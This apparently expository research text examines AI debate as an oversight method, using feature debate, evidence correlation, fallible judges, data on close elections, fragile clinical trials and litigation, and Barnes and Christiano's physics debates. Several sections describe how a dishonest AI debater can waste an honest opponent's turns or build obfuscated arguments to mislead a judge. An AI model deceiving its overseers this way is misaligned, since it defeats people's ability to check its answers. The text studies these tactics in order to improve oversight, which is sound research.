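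A longer debate lets each side show the judge more facts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a simple model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, such as what each paper found, and both debaters know all of them. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each, and they have to be truthful because the judge could check. After *N* turns each, the judge estimates the answer, treating the revealed features as if they were drawn at random. Each debater is rewarded for having given an answer close to that estimate.

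If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the debate gets it right, because either debater can reveal them all. With even one more feature, the debate can fail. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features are true, and the judge thinks each is equally likely to be true or false. Until the last feature is known, the judge's estimate stays at 50 percent, so both debaters do best by answering 50 percent. If the judge instead expects most features to be false, each true feature a debater reveals makes the judge confidently switch sides, much as nearly every reply did in the debate over the PFAS limits.

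The narrower the majority, the longer a debate has to run before the judge can be confident of the answer. Suppose the judge initially thinks that each of the 99 papers is equally likely to support the drug or not. Alice reveals one supporting paper per turn, and Bob one opposing paper. If 66 papers support the drug, Bob runs out after 33 turns and has to fill his remaining turns with irrelevant facts. After 40 turns each, the judge has seen 40 supporting papers and 33 opposing ones, and is 92 percent confident that most support the drug. If only 50 papers support the drug, the judge's estimate is still 50 percent after 49 turns each, and the answer becomes clear only when Alice reveals her last paper.

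A shrewder judge would take into account that the debaters choose what to reveal. When Bob could not produce a 34th opposing paper, this judge would know that the other 66 were on Alice's side. But with a 50–49 split, this judge would have to wait as long as the first judge.

Debaters can also waste each other's turns. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the dishonest side reveals an apparently fatal problem, and the honest side has to use a turn to reveal the fact that resolves it. In other versions, answering one such problem takes several turns. If Alice needs all 50 of her turns to establish a one-vote majority, having to answer even one such problem will stop her.

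Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If the debaters' rewards change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But this test can miss a close question. When the split is 50 to 49 and each side has 49 turns, the judge's estimate is 50 percent whoever goes first.

Longer debates help much more when most features hardly matter. Suppose each feature can change the quantity in question by at most half as much as the one before, and each turn reveals one binary digit of one feature. If the quantity can vary by at most *L* overall, the error after each debater has taken *N* turns is at most *L*/2^√*N*, with √*N* rounded down. This bound is *L*/32 after 25 turns each and *L*/1,024 after 100. A long enough debate can then settle any question with a margin greater than zero, provided the debaters know the digits. For Mercury's orbit,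 they would run out of known digits long before they could settle whether it stays stable.

In another version of the model, each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer, so the judge can add up the strengths of the arguments, measured in log-odds. If both debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can often stop early. For example, if Bob's latest argument had a strength of 0.1 and he has five turns left, he can add at most 0.5, so he cannot win if he is further behind than that. When the two sides are nearly level, the judge usually has to hear every argument.

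### Independent and correlated evidence

In feature debate the facts are certain, but real evidence can be wrong, and more of it can make up for that. In their 2025 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced each question to the judge with a majority vote among several independent pieces of evidence. If each piece points the right way two thirds of the time, the vote quickly becomes reliable:

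| Independent pieces of evidence | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 11 | 12% |
| 51 | 0.7% |
| 101 | 0.03% |

The chance of error falls exponentially with more evidence, and is at most *e*^(−*s*/18) for *s* pieces of evidence. More evidence can therefore take a question off the knife edge. If the 99 papers split 50 to 49 and 101 independent reviewers read each one, the chance that the reviewers get any paper wrong is at most about 2.7 percent. That takes 9,999 readings but makes a one-vote majority fairly safe.

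The preprint used such votes to show that a claim with enough independent support has a stable argument under the older definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, independence does not make an argument more stable. For a vote in which all 101 pieces of evidence are right, ρ is 101/51, or nearly 2. In the worst case, the vote is therefore almost twice as likely to be wrong as any single piece of evidence.

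This worst case matters when errors have a common cause. By the same formula as for the state polls, measurements whose errors have a correlation of *c* are never worth more than 1/*c* independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would consider negligible, caps the effective number at 100:

| Measurements | Worth, if *c* = 0 | Worth, if *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
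| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 |

Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of σ and the true value is 0.05σ above the threshold. If the errors are independent, averaging 1,600 measurements puts the threshold two standard errors below the true value. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the standard error of the average never falls below 0.1σ, however many measurements people take. With normally distributed errors, the average will then be on the wrong side of the threshold at least about 31 percent of the time.

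Evidence with different flaws helps more. If ten laboratories each have errors that affect all their own measurements but are unrelated to the other laboratories' errors, the cap rises from 100 to 1,000. A second method of measurement can therefore help more than thousands of repetitions of the first.

The judge cannot tell whether pieces of evidence are independent just by examining each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that judging independence takes outside knowledge, such as whether several studies used the same patients or the same faulty test. Alice and Bob could debate independence too, but they might have to settle whether the correlation is 0.01 or 0.001, which may be no easier than the original question.

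### Judges who make mistakes

The same problem arises when people try to make up for an unreliable judge. Chen and colleagues suggest wording a question in several ways, or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. This works well if the mistakes are independent, but one AI judge asked the same question in ten ways may make the same mistake each time.

According to Li and colleagues, experiments with language models provide some evidence that debate helps certain weaker models check the work of others. But AI judges can be easy to talk out of a correct answer. In a 2026 experiment, seven language models abandoned correct answers after one counterargument at rates ranging from 17.5 to 97.3 percent.

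Close questions leave little room for such mistakes. In the protocol with random picks, with three levels of five facts and every claim decided three to two, a careful liar may be caught in only one debate out of 27. If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest Alice never loses, and 80 debates are enough to catch a liar with 95 percent probability. If the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, an honest Alice loses 5 percent of her debates and a liar loses 8.3 percent. Telling them apart with a 5 percent risk of error either way then takes about 600 debates. If the judge is wrong 17.5 percent of the time, it takes about 2,800.

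Even these numbers hold only if the judge's mistakes are independent and somebody knows how often they happen. An honest Alice whose judge is wrong 8.3 percent of the time loses as often as a liar whose judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, so no number of debates will distinguish the two unless somebody measures the judge's error rate another way.

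## How common questions near a threshold are

People who use AI debate could leave all knife-edge questions undecided without losing much if these were one in a thousand, but not if they were one in three. Nobody has taken a census of yes/no questions, and anyone who did would first have to decide which questions count. Records exist for a few kinds of question, including elections, clinical trials and forecasts.

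### How the spread of margins sets the share

Suppose estimates are accurate to within 0.02 and the true quantities are spread evenly from 1 below the threshold to 1 above it. The knife-edge questions are then those within 0.02 of the threshold, a range 0.04 wide out of a total of 2, or 2 percent. If the quantities instead follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold with a standard deviation of 0.05, 31 percent of them fall in that range.

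| How the quantities lie around the threshold | Knife-edge share, error 0.02 | Knife-edge share, error 0.01 | Wrong answers, error 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from −1 to 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.05 | 31% | 16% | 12% |

(The last column assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02.)

When the error is small, the share of questions that fall within it of the threshold is roughly twice the error times the density of quantities at the threshold. Halving the error therefore roughly halves the share, whereas at a fractal boundary it may barely reduce the share.

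Assuming an even spread is probably too optimistic for the questions people argue about, because people often push quantities toward a threshold. For example, two political parties adjust their programmes until each attracts about half the voters. A regulator who keeps tightening a limit as long as total benefits cover total costs will stop where the two are nearly equal.

### Recounts

FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023* covers 6,929 US general elections, counting both ballot measures and races for offices from president to state judge. Thirty-six of them, or one in 192, led to a statewide recount. Recounts changed the winner in three elections, or one in 2,310.

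In all three reversals, the leader's margin in the first count was at most 0.06 percent of the votes for the top two candidates. In Washington's 2004 election for governor, Dino Rossi's lead of 261 votes became a lead of 129 for Christine Gregoire, out of about 2.7 million votes. The other two reversals were in Vermont's 2006 election for state auditor and Minnesota's 2008 election for the US Senate.

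FairVote considers a reversal plausible only if the initial margin is below 0.1 percent. Fifteen of the 36 recounts met that standard, and they made up 0.2 percent of all the elections. If winning margins were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, about half as many elections would have been that close, so margins cluster only mildly near zero.

The number of reversals is about what one would expect from these margins. Recounts moved the margin by 0.03 percent on average. Fifteen elections were within 0.1 percent, so if their margins were evenly spread, about 4.5 were within 0.03 percent. If half of the shifts favour the candidate who is behind, a little over two results should change, and three did.

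These counts leave out nearly all elections to the US House of Representatives, as well as primaries, which can also be very close. In 2024, 49 votes decided a primary for Washington state's public lands office, according to ABC News' *Don't count on a recount to change the winner in close elections*. A recount also cannot reveal a mistake that both counts share. In Florida in 2000, for example, the choice of which rejected ballots to include mattered more than ordinary counting errors. So 0.2 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often counting errors put a statewide result in doubt, but disputes over the rules could put a few more in doubt.

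How often a question falls near a threshold also depends on how it combines its parts. FairVote estimates that a single national vote for president would need a recount about once in 1,840 years, if national margins behave like statewide ones. With separate contests in 50 states and Washington, D.C., one of them should be close enough to need a recount about once every nine presidential elections, or 36 years. That recount can affect who becomes president only if the national result depends on that state, as it did in 2000.

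### Clinical trials

Close results are much more common in medicine. The fragility index of a clinical trial is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to lose its significance. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, calculated it as follows:

1. Take the group with fewer events, such as heart attacks or deaths.
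2. Change one patient in that group from "no event" to "event".
3. Test the difference between the groups again.
4. Repeat until the p-value reaches 0.05. The number of changed patients is the index.

Suppose one patient out of 100 on a new drug has a heart attack, compared with nine out of 100 on a placebo. The p-value is 0.02. One more heart attack in the drug group would raise it to 0.06, so the index is 1, even though the drug group would still have far fewer heart attacks.

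Walsh and colleagues examined 399 trials with significant results from five leading medical journals. The median fragility index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. Newer surveys of narrower fields mostly find lower values. They include *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*, which combines earlier surveys of bone and joint surgery; *The fragility index*, which covers trials in head and neck cancer; and *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*.

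| Field | What the survey covers | Median fragility index |
|---|---|---|
| General medicine, 2004–2010 | 399 trials | 8 |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 18 earlier surveys | 3 |
| Head and neck cancer | 123 trials | 2 |
| COVID-19, drug treatments | 36 trials | 2.5 |
| COVID-19, vaccines | 5 trials | 119 |

The index is a kind of margin, so it must be compared with an error to show whether a question is on a knife edge. One possible source of error is patients the researchers lost track of, whose outcomes are unknown. Walsh and colleagues found that the number of these patients exceeded the fragility index in 53 percent of the 306 trials that clearly reported it, or 43 percent when counting only patients lost from the group with fewer events. Not all of these results are wrong, because the missing patients would need to have had unusually bad outcomes to remove the significance, but the reported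 data cannot rule this out for roughly half of the trials.

Some fragile results turn out to be wrong. The LIMIT-2 trial gave intravenous magnesium or a placebo to 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks and found 24 percent fewer deaths with magnesium. Its fragility index was 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

A low index partly results from how researchers plan trials. They often recruit just enough patients to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the treatment works as well as they expect. The expected result is then 2.8 standard errors from zero, while significance begins at 1.96. Even if every treatment worked exactly as expected, just over half of such trials would fall within one standard error of the significance threshold.

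These surveys show that whether a result is significant is often a close question. Whether the treatment works may be clearer, because several trials with p-values near 0.05 can together leave little doubt that a drug works. Lin and Chu (2022), in *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R*, also caution that the fragility index sometimes adds little to the p-value and that there is no accepted cut-off for calling a result fragile.

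### Forecasts near even odds

Forecasting websites, where many people estimate the chances of future events, offer some indirect evidence. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected questions from five such sites. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The combined forecasts of the sites' users averaged 0.149.

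If the forecasts are well calibrated, so that events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 at even odds and at least 0.24 between 40 and 60 percent. With an average score of 0.149, at most 62 percent of the forecasts (0.149/0.24) could have been in that range.

The true share is probably much lower. Forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent would have an average score of 0.167, and 20 percent of them would fall between 40 and 60 percent. A smooth spread with somewhat more forecasts near 0 and 100 percent can lower the average to 0.149, with about 17 percent of forecasts between 40 and 60 percent. This is a rough estimate, because different spreads can produce the same average score.

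The share of questions near a threshold also depends on who writes the questions and when someone checks the forecasts. Forecasting sites have little reason to ask questions with obvious answers. Many questions that start near even odds become nearly certain as news arrives before they close.

### Close disputes are more likely to reach a judge

The questions that reach a judge may be much closer to the threshold than the average question. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (George Priest and Benjamin Klein, 1984) explains why this should happen in court. A trial is expensive, so if both sides expect the same verdict, they can save money by settling for roughly the award they expect. They go to trial when the plaintiff rates the plaintiff's chances considerably higher than the defendant does, which happens most often when the case is near the legal threshold.

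To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that each side judges the strength of the case with an independent, normally distributed error, and that they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning is at least 30 percentage points above the defendant's. A case on the threshold then goes to trial about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 0.6 percent for a case three standard deviations of the error away. If cases are spread evenly up to 20 standard deviations on either side of the threshold, those within one standard deviation of it make up only 5 percent of all cases but about 62 percent of trials.

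Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of trials if both sides had equal stakes and few cases went to trial. The evidence is mixed. Langton and Cohen's *Civil Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005* (2008) reports that plaintiffs won 56 percent of general civil trials in US state courts, including 64 percent of motor accident trials but only 23 percent of medical malpractice trials.

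Malpractice cases may differ because a doctor's reputation is at stake as well as money. Doctors may also know better than their patients whether they made a mistake, and so settle the cases they expect to lose. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that when one side has private information, plaintiffs could win any share of trials.

Win rates are also an indirect measure of closeness. If half of all trials were easy wins for the plaintiff and half for the defendant, plaintiffs would win 50 percent without a single close case. A better test is whether two people who hear the same evidence reach the same verdict. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel ran a large survey in the 1950s in which judges agreed with the jury about who should win in nearly 80 percent of civil trials. In the simple model above, if judge and jury each make errors as large as the parties', they should agree in about 69 percent of trials,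 compared with 97 percent of all disputes. The survey result is closer to 69 percent, which supports the idea that trials are closer than other disputes, though most trials are still not evenly balanced.

Knife-edge questions could also become common in debate if developers use it only for questions that simpler checks leave open. Suppose that 2 percent of all questions are on a knife edge, and that a simpler check settles 95 percent of the other questions but none of the knife-edge ones. Knife-edge questions then make up 29 percent of what remains. That share rises to 67 percent if the check settles 99 percent of the others.

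But a simple check can also fail for reasons other than closeness to the threshold. A judge may be unable to tell whether a large program has a serious security flaw because the code is too long, even though the flaw is obvious to anyone who finds the right line. If checks fail only because questions are long or technical, knife-edge questions remain 2 percent of the total. Debate is meant for these long and technical questions, so developers need to know why the simpler check failed.

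This matters for prover-estimator debate, which guarantees honest answers only if unstable arguments are rare. With three levels of argument and ρ set to 3, it allows them on about 1 percent of questions, provided Alice recognises those questions and says that Bob's estimates are about right. If she does not recognise them, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows them on only about one question in 8,100. A set of questions that is 29 percent knife-edge would exceed both limits. Adding easy questions would lower the percentage but would not help Alice with the close ones.

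### The physics debates of 2020

The share of knife-edge questions understates how often debate has trouble, because a question with a clear answer can still have a fragile argument. Barnes and Christiano found this when they had people debate physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They wanted judges who could reason well but could not solve the problems themselves, so they chose people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

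Some problems were ambiguous, but debaters could resolve most disputes about the wording by asking a separate person, who did not see the debate, what the question meant. Once the meaning was clear, a physics problem of this kind had a definite answer, with no quantity close to a threshold.

The honest arguments were long. Barnes and Christiano published two partly completed examples. One had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The other had more than 20, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge. In the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim, one put its probability at about 100 percent and the other at 96 percent. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

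Suppose a finished argument has 60 claims, all of which must be right for the argument to hold. If each has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 55 percent chance. For the whole to have a 90 percent chance, each claim needs about 99.8 percent. An expert may reasonably be 90 percent sure of the answer from experience with similar problems, without being able to defend each of the 60 claims to that standard.

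Barnes and Christiano also thought that a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. To do this, the debater repeatedly picks and defends a claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true.

These examples show that the problem occurs in ordinary physics, but they don't show how often. Two honest arguments are too few to estimate a percentage from, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments. Barnes later suggested that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

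### How often does a true answer have a stable argument?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an optimistic possibility that all the questions that matter are either precise or noisy. In precise questions, such as mathematical proofs, every step has to be right, while in noisy ones, such as scientific findings, many pieces of evidence support the answer and a few can be wrong. Debaters could then write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The length of a proof would no longer matter much, because the computer would check every step.

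This would help with many arguments, but evidence from medicine suggests that noisy questions are not always stable. A trial whose significance depends on three patients is both noisy and fragile. Many practical questions also mix the two kinds. The estimated benefits of the PFAS limits come from a long calculation in which every step matters, and many of the inputs are uncertain measurements. Lean could be used to check the arithmetic, but not whether the inputs are accurate enough to settle a difference of $760,000.

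In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Barnes said it was easy to think of true answers without a compact, stable argument. Her example, credited to Christiano, is a model that learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated texts. It may translate a sentence correctly using patterns in a huge amount of text, but be unable to give a short argument that a person could check. She acknowledged that such cases might be relatively rare.

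Jacob Pfau, another participant, proposed a set of test questions that could help settle this. Each would ask whether a textbook uses a given theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is also correct, so the judge cannot settle the question just by checking the mathematics. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, as researchers do when they advise one another. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here, so the honest debater might have no stable argument despite having read the textbook's proof.

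Irving agreed that the question needs better experiments, saying that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate does significantly better, in the statistical sense, than some alternative. That requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

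The dispute is still unresolved. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' July 2026 paper, the open problems they list include when stable arguments can be found, in theory and in practice. Guan and Hou's training experiments from the same year tested whether models learned to be truthful, but did not measure how often a stable argument was available to them.

Researchers could measure this more directly with questions whose answers they already know. They could ask several experts to write the most stable argument they can for each answer and calculate ρ for every argument, as Bob does in Li and colleagues' protocol. A low ρ at every step would show that a stable argument exists, but a high ρ would be harder to interpret because the experts might have missed a better argument.
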